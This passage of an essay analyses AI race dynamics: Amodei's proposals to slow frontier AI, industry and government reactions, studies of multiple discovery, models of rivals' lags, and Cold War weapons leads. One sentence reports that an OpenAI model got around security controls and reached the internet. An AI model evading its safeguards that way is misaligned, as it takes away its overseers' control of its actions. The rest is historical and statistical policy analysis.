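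2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they can find ways to check compliance.

Until the third step succeeds, Amodei would limit any slowdown to the American lead over China. This matches the case of bitter enemies in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, where the leader can slow down by no more than its lead. But 80,000 Hours estimates that lead at about six and a half months, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The gap helps explain why, in a passage Qian quotes, he wants to keep the lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Anthropic estimates that tighter restrictions could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough. ChinaTalk is more optimistic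 and argues that Chinese developers would also slow down if they had less American progress to copy.

Besides chip controls and measures against theft and distillation, one way to enlarge the lead is to develop AI faster. Qian notes that this includes using AI to improve AI, which is what Amodei wants to slow. Restrictions on China avoid that contradiction but could make China less willing to take the third step. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

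In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei also describes a tension in Anthropic's own position. He argues that good safety practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best for the leading company, but staying in front also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build the technology first.

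Alongside that essay, Anthropic took two steps on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

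Six weeks is about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead, so Anthropic could do this several times before using up the American lead over China. But it could easily lose its lead over OpenAI in that time. Anthropic gives up much less with the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would reach a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would add up to at most 84 days. He compares the promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving towards a cliff in thick fog.

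There is also reason to doubt that Anthropic had slowed down before then. Early that November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

### How others responded

Other developers quickly welcomed the September essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. OpenAI promised to let in independent evaluators too, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

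That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and gained access to the internet. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each threshold. They also wanted common standards, so that companies that spend more time on safety don't lose out to those that spend less.

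Governments were less receptive. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*) and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and keep it out of the rules for AI. Stimson had worried that an offer from a country visibly holding on to its advantage would provoke this reaction.

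The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House signed a voluntary accord with leading developers. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his evaluators. Binding limits on speed would need a law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but Trump will still be president. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China policy all year.

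### When nobody is clearly ahead

Suppose two American companies have each promised to slow down if they lead by at least two months. One is a month ahead of the other, and both are more than six months ahead of any Chinese developer. Neither has to slow down, even though both could lose six months and still be ahead of every Chinese developer. If the first company's lead grew to three months, it would have to slow down only until the lead had shrunk to two, which would add one month of caution. The second company would still not have to slow down.

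Companies can also disagree about who is ahead. Bauschard asks which abilities should count, how large a lead must be and how long it must last, and the answers can change which company is ahead. A developer has reason to tell investors that it is winning and to tell critics that its rivals are too close for it to slow down. If it judges its own lead, outsiders can't hold it to the promise. Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to the industry, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay.

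The same problem arises between countries. Qian argues that Americans' fear of China has little to do with measured gaps in AI. If so, an official who fears losing with a six-month lead may well have the same fear with a twelve-month lead. The country would then keep trying to extend its lead and never decide that it was time to be cautious.

Amodei's second step partly addresses the problem that the leading companies are close to one another in the race. If all the American developers slowed down together, none would have to give up its place, and they could use up the country's lead over China. But companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, so the duty would fall largely on the government, which in 2026 did not accept it.

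A promise to slow down or stop need not depend on being ahead. Anthropic's earlier policy depended on danger, and OpenAI paused in September after an incident, even though it had close competitors. Stimson offered that the United States would stop if Britain and the Soviet Union did too. Promises like his can bind rivals even when they are level, but each rival needs a way to check that the others are keeping their promises. Independent evaluators could do this among American companies, but nobody has yet arranged anything similar between the United States and China.

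## How often the same discovery is made twice

A leader that wants to restrain its rivals or slow down for safety has to guess how soon they could match it without copying. Stimson guessed 4 to 20 years for the atomic bomb. The broadest evidence comes from multiple discovery, in which people make the same discovery independently. Kroeber, Merton and Lemley took this as a sign that most discoveries are close to inevitable. To learn about leads from it, we also need to know what share of discoveries people make twice and how long the second party usually takes.

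### Lists of famous cases

Researchers began by collecting examples of discoveries made more than once. Ogburn and Thomas listed about 150 in 1922. Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 closely. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent a decade searching by hand and found 1,434, which Li and colleagues describe as the largest collection to date.

These lists don't show how common duplication is, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. The 1,434 duplicates would be nearly half of all discoveries if people made 3,000 in the centuries Simonton searched, but about one in 2,000 if they made three million. Matt Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show only that duplication is possible.

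In the 1960s, the economist Jacob Schmookler raised a different objection, that many of the listed pairs are not the same invention, because people use one name for several devices that do a similar job. Charles Parsons usually gets the credit for the steam turbine of 1884, for example, but Carl Gustaf Patrick de Laval had invented a different type two years earlier. The historian Thomas Kuhn had a similar doubt about the conservation of energy, a standard example of multiple discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes his argument that its supposed co-discoverers had found separate pieces, which others soon put together.

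Schmookler's objection matters less in a race than in a history of ideas, because a rival that wants to generate electricity doesn't need Parsons's turbine, only one that works about as well. But the objection does mean that a long list of "the same" inventions may show that many people wanted a turbine without showing that anyone else would have arrived at a particular design.

The lists probably leave out many real duplicates too. Of Merton's 264 cases, 36 date from before 1700, and 92% of those led to strenuous fights over who came first. Only 33% of the cases from the first half of the twentieth century did. Merton suggests that scientists had come to expect others to be working on the same problems. But historians may also know mainly about the early duplicates that people fought over, because those fights left angry letters behind.

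### Counting papers and patents

To estimate a rate, we have to start from a defined population of discoveries and count the duplicates in it. Clancy reviews five attempts:

| Study | Population | What counts as a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects of 1,947 academics in 1966 | Someone else publishes the result first | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
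| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduces the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| Bikard | 29.3 million papers, mostly biomedical | Other papers repeatedly cite two papers side by side | Under 0.1% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million US patent applications | The patent office has to decide who invented first | 0.02% |

In Hagstrom's survey of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy doubles that figure to cover the whole project, assuming the average respondent was halfway through.

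The 63% and 2.5% figures are consistent only if these scientists had completed many projects. At 2.5% a project, someone would need to complete about 39 before the chance of losing at least one race reached 63%. Some respondents had presumably completed fewer, so 2.5% may be too low, or respondents may have counted results that only resembled their own.

Hill and Stein have the best data on duplicate discoveries. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and nearly all of them deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps a deposit confidential until the paper comes out. The deposits show which teams had finished the same work without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein count work as the same if the proteins are similar enough, even if they aren't identical.

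Painter and her colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and stayed in use. Clancy thinks their figure of 5.6% overstates how often the same discovery is made twice, because one author can introduce a word in two papers. Clancy suggests the true figure is nearer 2% or 3%.

Michaël Bikard's method, by contrast, undercounts repeated discoveries. He found 10,927 pairs of papers that scientists often cite together in the same parenthesis, as people do when they give joint credit for one idea. He also scores each pair for similarity so that users can set their own threshold for a duplicate, as he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The method yields many convincing cases but a poor estimate of how common they are, because a pair can qualify only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite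 both are available in full. If only a tenth of all the papers could have passed this test, the real rate would be about ten times the measured one.

The patent figure is the lowest. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office sometimes had to decide which of two applicants had invented it first. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014. Even if all of them were duplicates, as Clancy generously assumes, they would make up only 0.02% of applications. He points out that inventors have good reason to check for existing patents before spending much on a project, and the count misses anyone who checked and gave up.

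Clancy also looked at how often examiners reject an application because someone already has a patent on the idea. Examiners cited about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents as grounds for rejecting a later application over the following decade. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates that inventors recreate at most about 8% of patented inventions in a decade, or 0.8% a year. He doesn't put much weight on the number because it could include people who knew about the earlier invention and tried to adapt it, and it leaves out people who never applied because they had found the earlier patent.

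### Important inventions

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, got a very different result by looking only at important inventions. His *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found more than one independent effort for 105 of them (55%), and more than one party succeeded or nearly did for 72 (38%).

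The larger number includes people who only described a mechanism that might have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. The larger number also includes serious attempts that failed. Between 1786 and 1831, people in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a machine that could reap grain. The 38% is more relevant to a technology race, because a rival who has only described a weapon, or tried and failed to build it, can't use it.

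Potter tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's method of vulcanising rubber, which Hancock developed by working backwards from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Some cases were less clear. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody seems to know whether he used it. Potter usually accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent, so some copies may remain in his count. But failed efforts often leave no record, and he would have missed those.

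The rate varied little between electrical, chemical, medical and other types of invention. It also changed little between 1800 and 1970, though multiple successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century.

Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Two examples in Ione's *Multiple Discovery* (1999) show that a rival can have all the evidence it needs and still not make the discovery. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after noticing an image of his own bones on a photographic plate. Six years earlier, a scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a friend had made similar pictures and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube that produced the rays, had noticed that it fogged nearby plates, but he blamed a manufacturing defect. About fifty years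 before Alexander Fleming examined his mouldy dish in 1928, others had seen the same thing, but no antibiotic came of it.

Potter's list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. He treats this as only weak evidence against Clancy's worry, because he didn't separate the inventions people were looking for from the rest.

Li and colleagues studied scientific breakthroughs on a much larger scale, selecting 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a high "disruption" score. A high score means later authors cite the paper without citing the older work it drew on. When several such papers had displaced the same older paper, the researchers counted these papers as versions of one discovery. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each reworked Kurt Gödel's 1931 results on the limits of mathematical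 proof.

This shortcut can mislead because two papers can replace the same older paper and still discover different things. In a broader check, a disruptive paper and the work it displaced belonged to the same field 62% of the time, compared with the 1.5% expected by chance, but more than a third of the time they didn't. The method also can't show that two papers were independent. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper on DNA as a discovery made independently of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model. The study is better evidence that important problems attract several good answers than that separate teams keep finding the same answer.

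### Why the figures differ

The estimates run from 0.02% to 38%, or 55% if we count failures and descriptions. Much of the difference comes from how valuable the discoveries are. More people look for something they expect to be important, so more of them find it. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Most patents cover inventions that few people were pursuing, unlike the cases chosen by Potter and the compilers of the famous lists.

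Li and colleagues found the same unevenness in the number of discoverers. Merton had used a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a fixed average rate. If the average number of people who make each possible discovery is $\mu$, this model implies that nobody makes a share $e^{-\mu}$ of them. Among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share with two or more discoverers is

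$$1-\frac{\mu}{e^{\mu}-1}.$$

For this to equal Hill and Stein's 2.9%, $\mu$ has to be about 0.06, and nobody would ever make 94% of the possible discoveries. Potter's 38% gives a $\mu$ of about 0.9, and nobody would make 41% of them. For people to miss only 5%, which is closer to what "inevitable" suggests, 84% of actual discoveries would need more than one discoverer.

Those figures make science look more fragile than it is, partly because many people working on a discovery stop when someone else publishes it first. Li and colleagues also found that the Poisson model fits badly. In four sets of data, including Merton's own, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than the model predicts. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular discovery. Many people are close to making a few of them, but most would not have a second discoverer for a very long time.

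Most of these studies can detect duplicates only in the short period before everyone hears of a discovery. If a leader kept its work secret, rivals would keep searching for longer. A change at the US patent office provides some evidence of how much publication reduces duplication. In 2000 the office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. According to research that Clancy cites, later applications that overlapped with pending ones then fell by 5% to 15%. Ignorance of other people's work therefore caused some of the duplication, but most of it continued after the change.

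### Scientists cut off from one another

A better test would separate two groups of researchers for years and see how many of the same things they found. The First World War came close to this. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of each side's citations that went to the other side's work fell 85% from its prewar level.

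Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides before, during and after the war. For each paper they measured how similar its title was to the five closest titles from its own side and the five closest from the enemy's. Before 1914, the closest titles from each side were about equally similar to the paper's own. The enemy's titles then grew less similar every year until the war ended. Afterwards the gap stopped growing but didn't fully close.

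So the two groups moved on to different questions when they lost touch, which we wouldn't expect if the state of knowledge determined the next discovery. However, titles show what people worked on but not what they found. The war may also have given scientists on each side different problems to solve.

Soviet and American mathematicians were cut off from each other for much longer. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up whole areas of mathematics in which Americans did comparatively little. Clancy draws on a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis. Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on that kind of problem. American mathematicians also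 began to cite Soviet papers much more often.

But some important discoveries were made twice. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed that a fast way to solve one particular problem would give a fast way to solve thousands of others. Leonid Levin proved something roughly equivalent in Moscow at the same time. Whitty adds that in the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American, had developed a counterpart to Kolmogorov's way of measuring complexity.

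Suppose that America and the Soviet Union had been completely cut off from each other for 45 years, that Soviet mathematicians made discoveries at a steady pace, and that Americans had a 2.5% chance each year of finding any given one themselves. About 60% of the Soviet discoveries would still have been unknown in America at the end. With a 10% chance, it would have been about 22%. Nobody has counted the real number. Clancy doubts that the end of isolation did much for the overall quality of mathematics, and suggests that the most important ideas had either got through anyway or been found on both sides.

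In a case from cryptography, one party hid its work. With ordinary codes, two people have to share a secret key before they can communicate safely. Public-key cryptography removes that need. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in a secret 1970 paper that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

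Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with essentially the same method as Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially the same method as Cocks's. GCHQ's lead over the public researchers was therefore about six years for the idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's.

This is close to the situation of a leader that hoards its discoveries, because the Americans had nothing to copy. But it is only one case, and probably an unrepresentative one, because an agency can safely admit to a secret that others have since discovered but has good reason to keep quiet about one that nobody has.

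### From a rate to a wait

A *rediscovery rate* is the chance per year that someone else independently makes a given discovery. If that chance stays at $r$ every year, the probability that nobody has made the discovery after $t$ years is $(1-r)^t$, and the average wait is

$$\frac{1}{r}.$$

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Average wait | Chance that nobody has found it after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
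| 0.8% (Clancy's estimate from rejected patents) | 125 years | 85% |
| 2% | 50 years | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | 12% |

Clancy derives the yearly chance of 2% to 3% from studies of scientific papers, which give the chance that someone else gets there first during a project. He assumes that a project takes one year. If it takes two, the yearly chance is about half as large and the average wait about twice as long. The 10% is his illustration of what might be true for important work and isn't based on a measurement.

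For the average lag to be six months, rediscoveries would have to occur at a rate of two a year, which gives an 86% chance of at least one within a year. That rate is 20 times Clancy's illustrative rate for important work and about 80 times the rate for ordinary papers.

Hill and Stein's data suggest that some goals may be that crowded. If the median rate were 2.5% a year and rates were proportional to the number of submissions, the most popular group of proteins, with 50 times the median number of submissions, would have a rate of about 1.25 a year, or an average wait of under ten months. This calculation is very loose because the submissions in a group concern related proteins and are not all attempts at one discovery. But it shows that a rate of a few percent for typical research is compatible with a gap of months between parties pursuing the same goal.

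The difference matters for hoarding. In the earlier example based on Kokotajlo's model, the fastest project hides 10 innovations a year and is 30 ahead after three years. Suppose now that a rival rediscovers each hidden innovation at a rate $r$. If $G$ is the gap in innovations, it grows each year by

$$10 - rG.$$

If the rediscovery rate $r$ is 2.5% a year, the leader is 29 innovations ahead after three years, and if it is 10%, the leader is 26 ahead. At those rates, the leader can almost ignore rediscovery. If $r$ is two a year, its lead never exceeds 5 innovations, however long it keeps its secrets. A leader that hoards its discoveries therefore gains the most from those that nobody else thinks are worth looking for.

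### Several rivals with the same goal

In a race we usually know roughly how many serious competitors there are, so it's more natural to start from them than from a general rate. Suppose that $n$ equally capable rivals begin together, and that each takes $T$ years on average. Suppose also that each one's chance of finishing in the next month is always the same, however long it has been working. (The finishing times then have what statisticians call an exponential distribution.) The first rival finishes after an average of $T/n$ years. The other $n-1$ are then in exactly the position they were in at the start, so the expected gap between first and second is

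$$\frac{T}{n-1}.$$

If an average project takes five years, the expected gap is five years with two rivals, two and a half with three, one year with six, and six months with 11. So this model predicts a long lead in a race between two countries, even if they are equally good.

The model fits prospecting for gold better than building a reactor, because it implies that the second party learns nothing useful from its own efforts until it succeeds. Since $T/(n-1)$ is always larger than $T/n$, it also implies that the expected gap between first and second is longer than the expected wait for the first success. The history of mathematics has some striking exceptions. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann sketched a way to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as they get larger. Nobody managed a proof for 37 years, and then two people did so independently in 1896. Such cases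 are famous because of the coincidence, so they are weak evidence, but they do suggest that people made progress before anyone succeeded.

Now suppose that each rival has to complete $k$ stages one after another, that each stage is a matter of luck in the same way, and that the stages are equally long on average. Good and bad luck then partly cancel out. With two rivals and many stages, the expected gap is approximately

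$$\frac{1.13\,T}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For a five-year project, the gap is about 21 months with 10 stages and just under seven months with 100. Two rivals can therefore stay close without any copying if the work consists of many small steps, as Lemley says most invention does. If everything depends on one hard insight, they could end up years apart.

A real difference in ability adds up over a project instead of cancelling out as luck does. If one rival is 10% slower at every stage, it will finish a five-year project about six months later on average, and a late start adds its full length to that gap.

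Whitty's mathematical cases suggest that the gap also depends on whether a key idea has been published. He notes that near-simultaneous results often follow an "unlocking idea" that someone has already published. Yitang Zhang and James Maynard separately made major advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, using a breakthrough that other mathematicians had made in 2005. When such an idea is published, rivals who needed it can all resume work from the same point, but if it stays secret, only whoever found it can use it.

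Whitty also suspects that duplicates are rarer when a proof requires what he calls big machinery, meaning very long and specialised earlier results. His example is a 1977 graph-colouring problem that a doctoral student, Tom Fowler, solved in 1998 with a computer's help. Few people could use the necessary methods, and they mostly coordinated their work, so Whitty thinks there was hardly any chance of a second proof that year. Expensive equipment may similarly reduce the number of rivals developing a technology, and a smaller $n$ means a longer expected gap.

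### How long the second discoverer took

Intervals between duplicates range from hours, in the case of the telephone, to centuries. Most of the dates below come from Potter, Whitty and Ione:

| Discovery | Dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli numbers, found in Japan and Switzerland | 1712 and 1713 | 1 year |
| Electron microscope | 1931 and 1932 | 1 year |
| A theorem on the greatest flow through a network | 1954 and 1956 | 2 years |
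| Cocks's method of public-key cryptography | 1973 and 1977 | 4 years |
| X-ray images | About 1889 and 1895 | 6 years |
| Single-walled carbon nanotubes | 1950s and 1990s | About 40 years |
| Effect of penicillin mould on bacteria | 1870s and 1928 | About 50 years |
| Most of a theorem on groups of permutations | 1870 and 1979 | 109 years |
| Complete list of one type of regular tiling | 1619 and 1887 | 268 years |

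Averaging these intervals would make no sense, because people record the cases they find remarkable. The dates are also often publication dates. Takakazu Seki and Jacob Bernoulli were both dead when their work on the Bernoulli numbers appeared, so the real interval could have been much longer than a year. Isaac Newton developed calculus several years before Gottfried Leibniz did, but Leibniz published first, so the publication dates give the wrong order as well as the wrong length for the lead.

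Researchers who start from a full population of discoveries mostly count only duplicates made close together in time. Painter and her colleagues, for example, counted a duplicate only when two papers introduced the same term in the same year, so they could not have detected a rediscovery ten years later.

Most of the long intervals in the table involve work that people had ignored or had no use for. One mathematician suggests that the theorem of 1870 attracted no interest because it had little use until others had nearly finished classifying a large family of groups, more than a century later. Many of the short intervals involve problems that several people already wanted to solve. A technology race is usually like these, since the leader's rivals know what they are trying to build. The leader should expect them to match an important discovery eventually, but it can't tell from the record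 of duplicates whether that will take months or decades.

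## How long weapons leads lasted, and how the nuclear monopoly was used

Weapons programmes are better evidence than scientific discoveries of how long a lead in a race will last, because the rivals shared a goal and historians know when each reached it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the United States and the Soviet Union on six technologies that both considered strategically important, and finds lags of 1 to 60 months. The table covers five of those technologies and HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that was much stronger than any before it.

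| Technology | First | Second | Lag | How the follower got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought*-type battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months | Its own design |
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Largely a copy of a stolen design |
| Fusion bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months | Mostly its own design |
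| Intercontinental missile, first successful test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | Its own design |
| Intercontinental missile, in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months | Its own design |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Its own design |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years | Its own design, after American tests |

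Some of these lags depend on definitions. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953, nine months after the American test. But most of its power came from fission (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*), so 1955 is the better date. With intercontinental missiles, even which country came first depends on the definition. Bostrom puts the United States four months ahead, which fits the dates when the missiles entered service, but the Soviet Union tested one successfully 15 months before the United States did.

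Theft accounts for much less of the catching up shown in the table than the history of the atomic bomb might suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed their long-range rockets from Germany's wartime V-2. Historians still argue about how much Soviet scientists learned about the fusion bomb from spies and from the fallout of American tests, but most of the design seems to have been their own.

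The table includes only races in which the follower was rich and badly wanted to catch up. Other military leads have lasted much longer. For example, the United States had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and China's first, the J-20, entered service in 2017.

A leader can damage its own position by moving ahead, as Britain did with the *Dreadnought*. The ship carried ten heavy guns where most older battleships carried four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Britain had tried to keep as many battleships as the next two navies combined, and the new ship made nearly all of them obsolete. Germany could now compete by building new ships, without first matching Britain's old fleet.

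However, Britain may not have had a better choice. An Italian designer had published the idea in 1903, Congress had authorised two similar American ships, and Japan had started building one before Britain did. If Britain had waited, it would probably have lost its old advantage anyway and fallen behind in the new type. It kept its lead by building faster, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 28 of the new battleships against Germany's 16.

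### The race with Germany

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany, which turned out to be far behind. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938, and within months the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Scientists who had fled Hitler persuaded the American government that he might get the bomb first.

The basic ideas behind the atomic bomb occurred to people in several countries at about the same time. Before the discovery of fission, only two people had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in 1933 and 1934. Within about a week of learning about fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw that a chain reaction might be possible. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, German scientists in July, and British scientists early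 the next year.

Only the United States built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, although all five major powers had a programme, according to Ord. He reports that the American programme spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and two-thirds of the money went on construction. The United States led mainly because it was willing and able to pay for the factories.

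German physicists also measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. So they relied on heavy water, which came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme because a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Americans achieved a chain reaction that December. German physicists were still trying when Allied troops arrived in 1945.

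Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German programme, even though fear of it had led them to start their own. American agents did not find convincing evidence that Germany had no bomb until late 1944, when the Manhattan Project was near its peak. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because of this, but the others carried on. The United States then used the bomb on Japan, which had never been a serious competitor in the race.

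It was reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1939, when nobody could rule one out. The mistake was doing so little to find out whether Germany was still trying to build one. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States might not have paid for such a large project during the war, and every country that got the bomb might have got it later.

Americans made a similar mistake about missiles. After the first Soviet tests, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it found only four, while the United States had about 40.

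### How the Soviet Union caught up

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. He doubted it had enough uranium or good enough industry. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore.

Several scientists expected a much shorter monopoly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, told Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They also thought nobody could monopolise the raw materials. The Franck Report, which seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945, estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test, about a fifth of the time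 Groves had allowed.

Most officials seem to have been closer to Groves. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the government developed its policy on sharing control of the bomb believing that the Soviet Union was many years from having one. On 1 July 1949, about eight weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

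Soviet spies did much to shorten the American nuclear monopoly. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research in September 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked on the British project and then at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, provided a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages in total. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

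Spies also told the Soviets which approaches were worth pursuing. Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor needed uranium mixed evenly with the material that slows neutrons. They calculated that this would work only if they first enriched the uranium, which was extremely hard. In 1943 they learned that the Americans and British were using unenriched uranium, and they almost immediately worked out the right arrangement themselves. They also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium for a bomb.

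Ord reports that people often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying, which is much closer to the scientists' forecasts than to Groves's. But stolen plans couldn't make up for the Soviet shortage of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, who headed the Soviet programme, said that uranium taken from defeated Germany let the programme start its first reactor about a year earlier.

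American secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue to the bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that foreign journals contained almost nothing on fission and that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Ord dates the Soviet discovery of this silence to 1940, but Flerov's letter is from April 1942. Soviet intelligence already had reports from spies by then, so the silence probably mostly confirmed what the Soviets already suspected.

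The US government made a similar mistake in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out the most important technical details. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission interfere with the chain reaction. The government removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

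Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, and the Germans never discovered their own error about it. But Soviet physicists had published accurate measurements of graphite in an American journal in 1940. The Germans apparently missed them, and a leader can't count on its rivals to overlook published results.

### What the bombs could have done

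For much of its monopoly, the United States had few bombs. The government has since released figures for the size of the stockpile each year:

| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Other counts differ slightly, probably because the bombs were in parts and historians count those parts differently. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number at about seven in January 1946. That month, a military planning committee based a war plan on 196 bombs. The numbers were so secret that not even President Truman knew them, and he was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few bombs there were.

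The United States would have entered a war in 1946 or 1947 with enough bombs to wreck perhaps a dozen cities. Its air force had only a few dozen aircraft that could carry them, and these needed bases near the Soviet Union. Specialists needed about two days to assemble each bomb. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, and its army could probably have overrun much of western Europe.

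One reader of Grace's guide thought the United States might have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly made more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin had never cared about casualties. The stockpile figures support the second reader. The United States added only four bombs between 1946 and 1947, though it could have made them faster if it had wanted a war.

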